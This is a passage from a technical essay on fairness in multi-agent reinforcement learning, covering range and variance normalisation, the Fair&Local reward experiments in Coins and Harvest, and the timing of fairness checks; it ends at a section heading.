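Neither rule selects policy 5, but adding it changes which policy each one selects. The sum rule now selects policy 4 instead of policy 2, and the minimum rule selects policy 2 instead of policy 3. Under the sum rule, each point for A counts half as much as before, so A's return falls from 10 to 5. Under the minimum rule, A is now much further from its best result, so raising the minimum requires a higher return for A, which rises from 9 to 10.

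Karni and Weymark accept that such reversals are arguably unsatisfactory. Sprumont replies that a fair ranking should sometimes depend on what else is possible. Suppose a and b are the only options, and one person prefers a while another prefers b. Society has no reason to favour either option. Then option c becomes available, which the first person ranks below both and the second ranks above both. Option b is now each person's second choice, a compromise between two extremes, so someone who values compromise has a new reason to prefer it.

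Sprumont's reply shows that unchosen options can matter, but not that they should matter only when they change someone's best or worst result. He concedes that he knows of no compelling ethical reason for that restriction and defends it mainly on practical grounds.

Another response is to limit which options count. Sprumont, like Dhillon and Mertens, intends the set to include only options that are feasible and ethically acceptable. If A could get 24 only by trapping B in a corner, a designer could exclude policy 5 before calculating the ranges. It is less clear what to do if A could get 24 through an innocent stroke of luck.

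Some tasks have no best result to normalise against. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, point out that income has no upper limit. They also object that range normalisation handles different attitudes to risk inconsistently. Suppose three people can each consume between 0 and 100 units, and their utilities are x, √x and the cube root of x, so each is more risk-averse than the one before. At 22 units each, one more unit raises the second person's normalised utility more than the first's, but the third's less than the first's. Compared with the first person, greater risk aversion therefore raises the second's priority but lowers the third's.

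Fleurbaey and Zuber instead give everyone's utility the same level and slope at the poverty line. If people are risk-averse, anyone below the line then has priority over anyone above it, and new options at the top of the range don't affect the comparison. The designer has to choose the poverty line. For agents that earn a fixed reward per apple, equal slopes make each apple count the same for everyone, so the method compares numbers of apples.

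### When a low ceiling looks like satisfaction

Suppose policy 4 disappears from the original four. B's best possible return falls from 5 to 3.9, while A's range stays the same. The normalised returns for A and B are now 0.75 and 1 under policy 3, and 0.83 and 0.92 under policy 2. Policy 2 has the higher minimum, so it is chosen instead of policy 3. B's return drops from 3.9 to 3.6, although policy 3 is still available.

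Under the normalised sum, a narrower range instead makes each point for B count for more. The exchange rate rises from 2.4 to 3.1, which is still too low to change the choice from policy 2. A low ceiling therefore makes an agent look better off under the minimum and makes its gains look more important under the sum, whether or not the agent has enough.

Sen raised a related problem with measuring welfare by the satisfaction of desires. In *Inequality Reexamined* and other works, he argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often adapt by wanting less, and can then seem satisfied while they lack basic things. Range normalisation based on their preferences would have the same problem, because someone who has stopped wanting more than a little food would score 1 once they had that much.

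According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, advocates of the 0–1 scale have often treated it as a principle of fairness, under which everyone's best option counts equally whatever they feel. Its defenders usually deny that it measures satisfaction. Karni and Weymark likewise say their method treats individuals as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even if they don't.

This defence is weak when B's range is small because B has been badly treated, since giving each agent's range equal weight then takes the bad treatment for granted. Equal weighting also gives an agent with almost nothing at stake as much influence as one with a great deal at stake. Fleurbaey and Zuber recall an example from the economists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which a rich person and a poor person face small gambles over $1, and the dollar counts the same for both on the 0–1 scale.

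A designer can reduce the problem by measuring each agent's range over the options it would have in fair conditions. If B's best result stays at 5 after policy 4 disappears, the normalised minimum still selects policy 3. The designer then needs to know what B's prospects should have been, and can't infer this from B's actual returns and preferences.

### Agents that misreport their range

Agents can gain by lying if a designer asks them for their best and worst results. Suppose the designer chooses the policy with the highest minimum normalised return, and B falsely claims that it could get 10 somewhere else. All of B's normalised returns halve, so policy 4 now has the highest minimum, and B gets 5 instead of 3.9.

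The same lie would backfire under the normalised sum. A point for B would count only as much as 1.2 points for A, so policy 1 would win and B would get 2 instead of 3.6. B does better under the sum by making its range look narrower. If it claims it would get 2 even without a joint policy, its range shrinks from 5 to 3 and policy 4 wins. The designer can't disprove either lie by looking at B's returns under the four policies.

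Changing the normalisation won't fully remove the incentive to lie. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, notes that no normalisation satisfying the Pareto condition is immune to lying unless one individual dictates the result. Designers of learning agents can often measure returns instead of asking for them, but the measured extremes then depend on which policies they try.

### Normalising by variance

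In 1970, Sen objected that the 0–1 scale is only one of several equally symmetrical scales. A designer could instead set each individual's worst option to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1 across all options. MacAskill and colleagues think there is a principled way to choose between scales, and tentatively favour dividing each individual's utilities by their standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities have the same variance.

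In the running example, if having no joint policy counts as a fifth outcome, the standard deviation is 4.26 for A and 1.74 for B. A point for B then counts as much as 2.45 points for A. This ratio is almost the same as under range normalisation, and policy 2 again has the largest sum.

Range normalisation and dividing by the standard deviation give different results when extreme values are rare. Suppose half of A's options are worth 0 and half are worth 1, while 1% of B's options are worth 0, 1% are worth 1, and the rest are worth about 0.5. Both ranges already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation does not change these numbers, and A dominates most decisions. The standard deviation is 0.5 for A and 0.07 for B, so dividing by it makes B's differences count about seven times as much relative to A's.

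MacAskill and colleagues mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, although they mean their conclusion to apply to individuals too. In their example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a theory on which outcomes range from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying. Under range normalisation, a lie is as wrong on the second theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is on the first, so she may not lie to a murderer to save her family. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that this gives the second theory far too much influence.

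One argument for variance uses voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election when all the ways other people could vote are equally likely. If one individual's utilities get slightly more weight, the chance that this changes society's choice between two options is roughly proportional to d, the difference in utility between them for that individual. Equalising this chance for everyone means equalising the average of d over pairs of options, which is called the mean absolute difference.

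But an individual also benefits more from changing a decision when d is large. MacAskill and colleagues therefore multiply the chance of changing it by the benefit, which makes the expected gain proportional to d². The average of d² over pairs of options is twice the variance, so equalising the expected gain means equalising the variance. They consider this version more natural because it accounts for how much an individual gains from a decisive vote as well as how often their vote is decisive.

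Their other argument uses the distance between an individual's utilities and complete indifference. With straight-line distance, it also supports variance normalisation. If distance depends only on the largest deviation, it supports range normalisation instead. So the idea of an equal say doesn't by itself rule out range normalisation.

Variance normalisation doesn't solve the problem of unchosen options either. Here too, adding policy 5 moves the largest sum from policy 2 to policy 4. Variance also depends on how many versions of an option the designer counts. If the designer counts ten nearly identical versions of policy 4, a point for B counts as much as 1.9 points for A instead of 2.45, while the ranges stay the same. MacAskill and colleagues deal with this by fixing in advance how probable each option is, but a designer needs some basis for choosing those probabilities.

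Both methods have a further problem if a designer normalises separately for each decision. When there are only two options, every agent with a preference then has the same amount at stake, so choosing the option with the largest sum is the same as taking a majority vote. Suppose three agents rank three options as X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the pairwise choices form a cycle. MacAskill and colleagues therefore normalise across all the decisions that might arise. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can still recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory a person takes seriously.

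A designer doesn't always need an exact exchange rate. Policy 2 has the largest weighted total whenever a point for B is worth between 1.25 and 3.33 points for A, so a rough judgement of about two is enough. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops this middle position between exact comparisons and none. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, shows that even very noisy comparisons can often identify an option close to the best total in a large population that meets certain statistical conditions. With two agents, there are too few errors to average out, and a wrong judgement about B's unit directly affects what B gets.

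## Range-normalised fairness in learning agents

Economists developed range normalisation for choosing between options that everyone already knows. Learning agents discover their options during training, so a designer using it in a reward has to estimate each agent's range as they learn. Demir and colleagues built a reward that does this. They argue that penalties for unequal rewards backfire when agents differ, because one agent can earn less than another even if both cooperate fully.

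### Asymmetric social dilemmas

In a two-player dilemma, each player has its own payoffs R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for exploiting a cooperator and S for being exploited. Demir and colleagues call the dilemma asymmetric if the usual inequalities hold for both players but at least one of the four payoffs differs between them. In a longer game, they apply the same test to the returns that cooperative and defecting policies earn from a given state. The definition is based on raw numbers, so a dilemma also counts as asymmetric if the players' payoffs differ only in their units.

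Their example has two prisoners, whose payoffs are minus the number of years they serve. The second prisoner has a prior conviction, which adds five years to any sentence.

| First prisoner | Second prisoner | Payoffs | Gap | Normalised payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3, −5 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −8 | 8 | 1, 0 |
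| Defects | Defects | −2, −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The first prisoner's payoffs range from −3 to 0 and the second's from −8 to −5. Under mutual cooperation, the first receives −1 and the second −6, a gap of 5. Normalising each payoff by its range removes this gap, since (−1 + 3)/3 and (−6 + 8)/3 both equal 0.67.

The raw gap is the same for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and it is smallest when the second prisoner exploits the first. Inequity aversion therefore gives the second prisoner a further reason to defect. With a weight of α on being behind, its utility is −6 − 5α if both cooperate and −5 − 2α if it defects against a cooperator, so defecting gains it 1 + 3α, compared with 1 without inequity aversion. The first prisoner's aversion to being ahead, with weight β, favours cooperation. If β is above 1/3, the first prisoner does better by cooperating whatever the second does. The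 prediction is then that the first cooperates and the second exploits it, and together they serve eight years instead of the seven they would serve if both cooperated.

If the penalties use the normalised gaps instead, neither prisoner is penalised for mutual cooperation, and the penalty for exploiting the other is β. Each prisoner gains one year by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is stable if β is at least 1. The required weight rises from 1/3 to 1 because a gap of three years now counts as a gap of 1. Mutual defection is also stable, so the change makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

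The prisoners' example is a favourable case for range normalisation because the second prisoner's payoffs equal the first's minus a constant. Range normalisation can also be applied to the four asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas that Demir and colleagues reproduce from experimental research.

| Game | Payoffs if both cooperate | Normalised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Sheposh and Gallo (1973) | 4, 12 | 0.88, 0.88 |
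| Beckenkamp and colleagues (2007) | 12, 8 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Charness and colleagues (2007) | 10, 13 | 0.73, 0.85 |
| Andreoni and Varian (1999) | 6, 7 | 0.67, 0.64 |

In the first two games, one player's payoffs are a fixed multiple of the other's, so normalisation makes the players equal. In the Charness game, it leaves the second player ahead by 0.12 even when both cooperate. In the Andreoni and Varian game, the second player has the higher raw payoff but the first player has the higher normalised one. Normalisation removes the gap under mutual cooperation only if R is the same fraction of the way from S to T for both players, which the definition of an asymmetric dilemma doesn't require.

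### Three changes to the social term

Demir and colleagues start from inequity aversion and social value orientation with a target of 45°, two rewards that encourage equality. Both compare agents by their smoothed rewards, which are running totals in which older rewards count for less. The new versions, called Fair&Local, change three things.

The smoothed reward e is first rescaled to each agent's own range:

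êᵢ(t) = (eᵢ(t) − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ) / (eᵢᵐᵃˣ − eᵢᵐⁱⁿ)

Here eᵢᵐⁱⁿ and eᵢᵐᵃˣ are agent i's lowest and highest smoothed rewards so far, including the initial 0. The rescaled value replaces e only in the social term. The agent's ordinary reward does not change, so an apple worth 1.5 still brings 1.5.

Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change ê, so two agents that collect apples at the same times have the same ê, even if an apple is worth more to one of them.

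Rescaling also removes an ambiguity in social value orientation, an angle calculated from the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own. An agent with a reward of 2 has an angle of −45° if the others average −2, and so does an agent with a reward of −2 if the others average 2. The first agent may be selfish and the second very generous. Since the rescaled value ê is never negative, negative angles can't occur.

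Each agent i also has its own weight φᵢ, which multiplies the social term. Under inequity aversion, the agent uses φᵢα and φᵢβ in place of α and β. Under social value orientation, it uses φᵢw in place of w. Demir and colleagues want agents with more influence on the environment to have a higher φ, so that they face a stricter standard. The weight is a blunt way to do this because it raises α as well as β, which gives an influential agent a stronger reason to act against agents that are ahead of it as well as to avoid being ahead itself.

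The last change limits the information agents have about one another. Each agent stores an estimate of every other agent's ê and the step at which it was last observed. When agent A can see agent B, it gets B's current value. If agent C is out of sight, A copies the most recent estimate of C held by any agent it can see. For example, if B has the most recent estimate and saw C ten steps ago, A gets C's ê from ten steps ago.

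As printed, the procedure makes A copy a neighbour's estimate even if A's own is more recent, though a programmer could easily correct this. More importantly, the change removes the need for a central source of information, but each agent still has to transmit its rewards to any agent that can see it. Mohamed and colleagues go further by withholding those rewards and having each agent estimate them from its own experience.

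### Coins and Harvest with unequal agents

Demir and colleagues trained their agents with independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns how much return to expect from each action and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. The experiments use Coins with two agents and Harvest with ten. In this version of Harvest, a zap removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of taking points from it. Each game has one variant with unequal rewards and one in which the same action has different effects.

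| Variant | How the agents differ |
|---|---|
| Coins, rewards | One agent gets 1.5 per coin and loses 3 when the other takes its coin; the other gets 0.5 and loses 1 |
| Harvest, rewards | Five agents get 1.5 per apple and five get 0.5 |
| Coins, spawning | When the "spawn-biased" agent takes the other's coin, only its own colour appears for 25 steps |
| Harvest, zapping | Five "wide-zap" agents have a beam with a larger radius |

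To check that each variant was still a dilemma, Demir and colleagues forced different numbers of agents to cooperate and measured everyone's returns. Cooperating meant leaving the other agent's coins alone in Coins, and not zapping or picking apples where they were scarce in Harvest. In all four variants, defecting brought an agent higher returns than cooperating.

They then trained each method ten times, for about five million steps, with episodes of 500 steps in Coins and 1,000 in Harvest. They present the results as learning curves with 95% confidence intervals and give no table of final returns.

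In Coins with unequal rewards, selfish agents took coins of both colours, and their average returns fell to about 0. This follows from the payoffs if each agent takes equally many coins of each colour. The high-reward agent gains 1.5 for each coin it takes and loses 3 whenever the other agent takes one of its coins, which happens half as often, so its gains and losses cancel out. The same happens for the low-reward agent.

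Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but it worked poorly for the high-reward agent. With the Fair&Local version, both agents took only their own coins and learned to do so faster. Social value orientation helped only a little in its original form and considerably more in the new one. The original version had also done worse than inequity aversion in symmetric Coins, even with its best settings, so the unequal rewards don't fully explain its weakness here.

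If the two colours appear equally often, full cooperation in this variant gives the high-reward agent about three times the other's return. When both agents defect by taking everything, both end with about 0. The outcome that Demir and colleagues call fair is therefore much less equal than the one they want to avoid. A designer who only minimised the gap between returns would prefer mutual defection.

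A designer who maximised the total would also have a problem, because they would have no reason to protect the low-reward agent's coins. If the high-reward agent takes one of these coins, it gains 1.5 and the other loses 1, so the total rises by 0.5. The total rises by the same amount if the low-reward agent takes the coin.

In the spawning variant, selfish behaviour hurt the spawn-biased agent most. It took the other agent's coins, which filled the board with coins of its own colour, and the other agent then took most of those. Inequity aversion led to more cooperation, and its Fair&Local version reached full cooperation much faster. The new version of social value orientation also did better than the original.

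In the zapping variant of Harvest, selfish agents fought a lot, and those with a wide zap hit others more often than standard agents did. Inequity aversion raised returns and reduced the fighting but widened the difference between wide-zap and standard agents. Under both Fair&Local versions, agents zapped less and the two types behaved more alike.

### Two failures of equality in Harvest

The most striking results come from Harvest with unequal rewards, where each of the original methods failed in its own way.

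Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents stopped moving. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalties these agents received for falling behind. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

The size of the penalty follows from the settings α = 3, a discount factor of 0.99 and λ = 0.9. If all ten agents pick apples equally fast, each apple adds about 9.2 times its value to the smoothed rewards over time. Five of a low-reward agent's nine companions earn 1 more per apple than it does, so its average penalty is at least 3 × 5/9 × 9.2 = 15.3 per apple. That is about 31 times the 0.5 it earns from the apple, even though it behaves exactly as the high-reward agents do.

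However, the formula doesn't give the agent a reason to stop. One more apple would bring 0.5 and reduce later penalties by about 7.6 in total. The agents more likely stopped because they couldn't learn from such a signal. The penalty depends mostly on what the others earn, so the effect of the agent's own apples is hard to detect. Inequity aversion can also fail in this way without any asymmetry, as it did in Mohamed and colleagues' seven-agent Harvest. In Demir and colleagues' experiments, though, it did better than selfish learning when all ten agents were alike, so unequal rewards seem to have caused the failure there.

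Under social value orientation, the low-reward agents kept harvesting but appeared to attack the high-reward ones. If all agents pick equally fast, the reward angle is about 65° for a low-reward agent and 32° for a high-reward one. Both incur penalties for missing the 45° target, although neither has exploited anyone. A low-reward agent can move closer to the target by zapping a high-reward agent, which then earns nothing for 25 steps.

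The evidence for targeted attacks is indirect. Demir and colleagues report how many agents each type zapped and a "peace" score, which falls as agents spend more time out of the game. Each zap lowers the score of the target's group by 0.025, from a maximum of 5. Both types zapped equally often, but the high-reward agents had the lower score, so they must have been zapped more. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents singled them out. The same figures could arise if high-reward agents mostly zapped one another, for example because they gathered around the same apples. A count of who zapped whom would show which explanation is correct.

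The Fair&Local versions largely removed both problems. With rescaled inequity aversion, both types of agent harvested actively, zapped less and left apples to regrow. With rescaled social value orientation, the difference in peace scores disappeared and the apples lasted longer than under the original method.

### Which change made the difference

Demir and colleagues compare the original methods with versions that include all three changes. They don't test the changes separately, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one contributed, though some details of the experiments narrow the possibilities.

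Local feedback can't explain the improvement in Coins, because each agent there can see the whole board. In the zapping variant of Harvest, differences between the agents' ranges probably don't explain much either. According to an appendix, there was no clear difference in range between wide-zap and standard agents, so rescaling had little to correct. The improvement there must have come from the weights, the local feedback or the change in the overall size of the penalties.

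The claim that local feedback works as well as global information also lacks a direct test. The agents with global information used the original rewards, while those with local information had rescaled rewards and individual weights. Isolating the effect of information would require testing the rescaled and weighted reward with global information too. The appendix does show that agents' estimates of one another stayed fairly recent, especially under social value orientation, where the agents moved and met more often.

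The weights deserve a closer look because they differ a great deal.

| Agent type | Inequity aversion, Coins | Inequity aversion, Harvest | Social value orientation, Coins | Social value orientation, Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-reward | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Standard | 13.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 1 |
| High-reward | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Wide-zap | – | 6 | – | 1.5 |
| Spawn-biased | 8 | – | 1.5 | – |

Demir and colleagues write that they chose φ according to the environment and the degree of asymmetry, but they give no rule for calculating it. For the original methods, they searched for the best values of α, β and w and checked these in the symmetric games. The new versions had additional settings chosen for each asymmetric game, so some of their advantage may come from that extra tuning. For an even comparison, the original methods would also need individual weights. Demir and colleagues suggest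 that agents could learn the weights during training.

The spawn-biased agent has a lower weight than the standard agent it plays with, although its actions have the larger effect. This seems to contradict the principle behind φ, possibly because the extra effect works against the spawn-biased agent, so the standard agent has the advantage. If so, φ would track advantage instead of influence, and a designer would need to know which to use when they conflict.

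The weights for unequal rewards also have less effect than the principle suggests. In Coins, the high-reward agent's weight is three times the low-reward agent's, but so are its ordinary rewards and losses. Dividing its reward function by 3 doesn't change which policy is best for it and gives exactly the low-reward agent's reward function, so both agents face the same standard relative to their own rewards. In Harvest, the high-reward agent's weight is only 1.5 times as large, so relative to its own rewards it faces half the low-reward agent's penalty. Only the wide-zap agents, which earn the same per apple as everyone else, clearly face a stricter standard.

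The new reward therefore makes the reward variant of Coins symmetric again. The experiment is good evidence that rescaling can remove an arbitrary difference in units, but it gives little indication of how the method would perform if one agent's advantage were more than a difference in scale.

Multiplying all of a selfish agent's rewards by 3 doesn't change its incentives, yet selfish low-reward agents in Harvest zapped more than selfish high-reward ones. The difference presumably comes from the learning algorithm, which can respond differently to large and small rewards. Some of the contrasts between agent types may therefore result from Q-learning rather than unequal incentives.

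Demir and colleagues define fairness as how far each agent gets along its own range, but they don't report this. Their results measure cooperation instead, through returns, the share of coins that agents took in their own colour, zapping, peace and sustainability. The experiments support the claim that their reward promotes cooperation among unequal agents, at least for two types of agent and a three-to-one difference in rewards.

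### High scores for agents with very little

Demir and colleagues don't discuss or test several consequences of the rescaling formula. The most important is that an agent at its own historical best always scores 1, however little it has.

Suppose a low-reward agent eats its first apple, worth 0.5. Its smoothed reward is 0.5, which is also its maximum, so it scores 1. A high-reward agent has a smoothed reward of 3 and once reached 6, so it scores 0.5. The low-reward agent therefore incurs a penalty for being ahead on the rescaled measure, and the high-reward agent incurs one for being behind. Before the first apple, the low-reward agent's minimum and maximum are both 0, so the formula divides 0 by 0 and a programmer has to add a rule for that case.

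The range of rewards an agent has observed can also differ from the range it could achieve. Suppose B could reach a smoothed reward of 6 with a better policy, but has never had more than 1 because other agents have always kept it away from the apples. At 1, it gets the maximum score. Range normalisation already has trouble with agents whose best possible result is low, and here it can treat an agent that could do much better as if it were one of them. B's score would be right only if B had a fair chance during training.

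An unusually good result causes the opposite error. If an agent once reached 10 in a rich patch and usually has 4, it scores 0.4 from then on, while an agent that has never had more than 4 scores 1. The formula doesn't specify whether the record restarts with each episode. Restarting would limit this error to one episode, but every agent would then score 1 at its first reward of each episode.

Agents may also get their highest smoothed rewards early in training, when they have not yet learned restraint and strip the patches. Sustainable picking would then score below 1, as mutual cooperation does in the prisoners' example, where a prisoner scores 1 only by exploiting the other.

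The prisoners' example doesn't carry over exactly to a game with many steps, either. Suppose both prisoners defect for a long time and then cooperate for a long time. The first prisoner's payoff rises from −2 to −1 and the second's from −7 to −6. Because both smoothed rewards started at 0, the first prisoner is now halfway between its minimum and its maximum and scores 0.5, while the second is only a seventh of the way up and scores 0.14. Their scores differ because of the second prisoner's five extra years, even though they behaved identically. The rescaled formula exactly cancels the effect of multiplying an agent's rewards by a constant, as in the experiments, but not the effect of adding a constant at every step.

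A designer could avoid most of these problems by measuring the ranges separately. Demir and colleagues forced agents to cooperate or defect, and obtained returns for each type of agent under different levels of cooperation. Those returns could provide a minimum and maximum that don't depend on what happens during training. However, someone would have to define cooperation and defection for the task in advance, which is easy in Coins and harder in most other settings.

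### Other evidence on unequal agents

The theoretical paper *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) similarly separates fairness from equality. It studies strategies that let one player enforce a chosen relationship between both players' expected payoffs. In its asymmetric donation game, each player can give the other a benefit at a cost to themselves, and the costs and benefits may differ between players. A strategy is fair in the paper's sense if it keeps the payoffs on the line between those for mutual defection and those for mutual cooperation.

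Suppose A's help costs A 1 and gives B 5, while B's help costs B 1 and gives A 3. If both help, A gets 2 and B gets 4, and if neither does, both get 0. Fairness then requires B to get twice as much as A. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, enforces equal payoffs in the symmetric game, but equal payoffs would not be fair in this asymmetric one.

This standard uses different reference points from range normalisation. In the example, A's payoffs run from −1 to 3 and B's from −1 to 5, so mutual help puts A at 0.75 and B at 0.83, and range normalisation still counts B as ahead. If the scale instead ran from 0 at mutual defection to 1 at mutual cooperation, both players would be at 1 whenever they cooperated, in this and every other asymmetric dilemma. That scale would suit Demir and colleagues' purpose better, since they want to avoid penalising agents that cooperate. To use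 it, a designer would have to know the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and exploited agents could have negative values.

Asymmetry makes cooperation harder in experiments with people, but the results differ on who stops cooperating. Demir and colleagues cite several studies in which disadvantaged players defected more often, and one in which players with high rewards were less likely to cooperate. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people received $20, $50 or $80 and could contribute to a common fund. People with $20 or $50 contributed as much in mixed groups as in groups where everyone had the same amount, but people with $80 contributed much less in mixed groups. This seems to reflect reluctance among advantaged players more than resentment among disadvantaged ones, so a penalty for falling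 behind would not address it.

Janssen and Rollins (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation in asymmetric commons dilemmas*, report field experiments in which people with unequal positions shared a resource. Groups that achieved high efficiency also had higher equity than the others, and the paper compares this pattern with long-lasting irrigation systems that users govern themselves. A more even division therefore accompanied cooperation in these experiments, whereas raw equality disrupted it in Harvest. The two results are compatible because people can agree on an arrangement that takes their positions into account, and successful cooperation may leave more to share.

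In Kim and Sycara's Harvest experiments, inequity aversion did poorly when the learning agents started from unequal positions. These results fit the diagnosis of Demir and colleagues but don't test range normalisation.

Proportional fairness is also unaffected by reward scales, and it doesn't require estimating a minimum or maximum. But it can't handle the losses in Coins without an added constant, and the agents need to know how much the others can expect to earn. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, all agents earned the same reward per apple, so the results don't show how well proportional fairness works when rewards differ.

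The closest independent test with unequal rewards is a Cleanup experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, in which apples were worth 2 to two agents and 1 to the other three. They compared agents that saw one another's true rewards with agents that estimated others' rewards using their own reward function. An agent of the second kind values everyone's apples at what an apple is worth to itself, so it effectively compares numbers of apples. For every social preference they tested, these agents divided the returns more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards and left the poorest agent better off, while total returns were similar.

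That result supports Demir and colleagues' view that seeing others' raw rewards can be unhelpful when agents value things differently. But the two high-value agents still ended with about twice the return of the others. Mohamed and colleagues describe this as a failure to divide by value, but it could count as fair under range normalisation because all the agents ate about the same number of apples.

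## Fairness at each step, over an episode and on average

A designer who has chosen a fairness rule still has to decide when to apply it. Suppose two agents take turns receiving a reward of 1 for ten steps. At every step one agent receives 1 and the other receives 0, but both end with a total of 5. A penalty on unequal rewards applies at every step if it is based on that step's rewards, but doesn't apply at all if it is based on the final totals.

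A third way to judge fairness is to average each agent's total over many episodes. If a coin toss at the start of each episode decides which agent receives 1 at every step, one agent ends the episode with 10 and the other with 0, but each agent's expected total is 5.

| Arrangement | At each step | Over an episode | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both receive 0.5 at every step | Equal | Equal | Equal |
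| The agents take turns | Unequal | Equal | Equal |
| A toss decides who receives everything | Unequal | Unequal | Equal |
| A always receives everything | Unequal | Unequal | Unequal |

Discounting makes turn-taking slightly unequal. With γ = 0.9, the agent that goes first has an 11% higher return, because each of its rewards arrives one step earlier.

### Checking the totals along the way

A designer can also compare running totals during an episode. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) describes two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. Under the first plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B receives the same in the last two. Under the second, each country receives 10,000 a month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total, but under the first, A is ahead by 20,000 after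 one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three, and people in B may fall ill while they wait.

Alamdari and colleagues define *long-term fairness* as a score for the totals at the end, *periodic fairness* as a score that combines checks at regular intervals, and *anytime fairness* as one that combines checks after every step. Under *bounded fairness*, an event such as the delivery of another million doses triggers each check.

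The designer also has to choose how to combine the checks. Adding up a separate inequality score for each check ignores who was ahead, so a lead for A can't offset an earlier lead for B. Alamdari and colleagues suggest instead measuring how far each agent is above or below the average at each check, adding up these signed differences for each agent, and squaring the sums. If two agents receive 1 at a time in the order A, B, A, B, then A is ahead or level at every check, and its differences add up to 1. In the order A, B, B, A, they add up to 0. The second order is therefore fairer by this measure, although both orders give each agent 2.

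### Fair chances and fair results

When returns are uncertain, the designer can apply the rule to each agent's expected return or to the returns that actually occur. Suppose a coin toss gives A and B returns of (9, 1) or (1, 9), while a safe joint policy always gives (4, 4). The table compares these with a policy that always favours A.

| Joint policy | Sum of logs of expected returns | Expected sum of logs |
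|---|---|---|
| Always (9, 1) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) | **3.22** | 2.20 |
| Always (4, 4) | 2.77 | **2.77** |

Each agent expects 5 before the toss, so the toss has the same score in the first column as a certain (5, 5). The second column shows the score of the actual result, which is log 9 + log 1 = 2.20 however the coin lands. The choice between the two makes no difference to a designer who maximises the plain sum, because the expected total equals the sum of the expected returns.

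In the second column, the toss scores the same as always favouring A, as Harsanyi's conditions require if (9, 1) and (1, 9) are equally good. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected that the toss is better because it gives B a fair chance. He accepted that individuals may care only about final results, but argued that social choices should also consider the process.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide for others should meet higher standards of rationality than in their private affairs. This assumes that valuing a fair chance is irrational, which is the point in dispute. The philosopher John Broome instead keeps expected utility by describing the results more fully. If B gets 1 without having had a chance at 9, B has suffered an unfairness as well as a low return, so this is a worse result than losing a fair toss. A designer who accepts this has to include the unfairness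 in the reward. But if any feature of the process can count as part of the result, the conditions for expected utility exclude very little.

An example from the economist Mark Machina (1989) shows why fair chances also require memory. A mother has one treat for two children and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. Her daughter wins the toss. If the mother considers only future outcomes, she is in the same position after each toss as before it, so she should toss again and never hands over the treat. Machina argues that she should take into account that her son has already had his chance.

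Some economists value both chances and results. Kota Saito (2013) combines them using the Fehr–Schmidt utility. A designer using logarithms could give weight δ to the first column and 1 − δ to the second. The toss then beats always favouring A for any δ above 0, as Diamond wanted, but it beats the safe policy only if δ is above 0.56.

*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) recommends averaging returns before applying the welfare function when a policy runs many times and rewards accumulate, and applying it to each result when a single run matters most. If the same two agents play 100 episodes with a new toss each time, both will probably end near 500, compared with 400 under the safe policy. But this argument for averaging first requires the same agents to return, and a patient who visits a hospital once gets no compensation from later patients' good luck.

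Zimmer et al. and Xu et al. apply their welfare functions to expected returns, so their objectives don't penalise a coin toss that decides which agent gets nearly everything. Researchers can also miss the resulting inequality if they average each agent's return over many episodes before calculating the Gini coefficient. Calculating the coefficient for each episode and then averaging would reveal the inequality.

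### Why the Bellman recursion fails

Many learning algorithms use the Bellman equation to break a long task into single decisions. The value V of a state s is the most an agent can expect from the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, s′:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)]

The equation leaves out past rewards. This is harmless when the objective is a sum, because past rewards add the same amount whatever the agent does next. Under a non-linear welfare function, past rewards can change which action is best.

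Suppose the last decision of an episode gives either 3 to A or 2 to B. If A and B have returns of 8 and 1 so far, the sum of the logarithms of their final returns is 2.40 after helping A and 3.18 after helping B. If their returns so far are 1 and 8, the sum is 3.47 after helping A and 2.30 after helping B. The surroundings and the available actions are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on them can make the right choice in both.

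Applying the welfare function to each step's rewards and adding up the scores gives turn-taking the same total as letting A receive everything. With 1 added to every reward to avoid log 0, ten steps of either score 10 log 2 = 6.93. Applying the function to the final totals, again with 1 added, gives 3.58 for turn-taking and 2.40 when A receives everything.

*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with n agents in which a policy that doesn't use past rewards has an expected Nash welfare of at most 1/n, while a policy that tracks them achieves 1. A simple case with two agents and two items shows why. Giving each item to a random agent divides them evenly only half the time, but a policy that tracks who got the first item can always give the second to the other agent.

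### Adding past returns to the state

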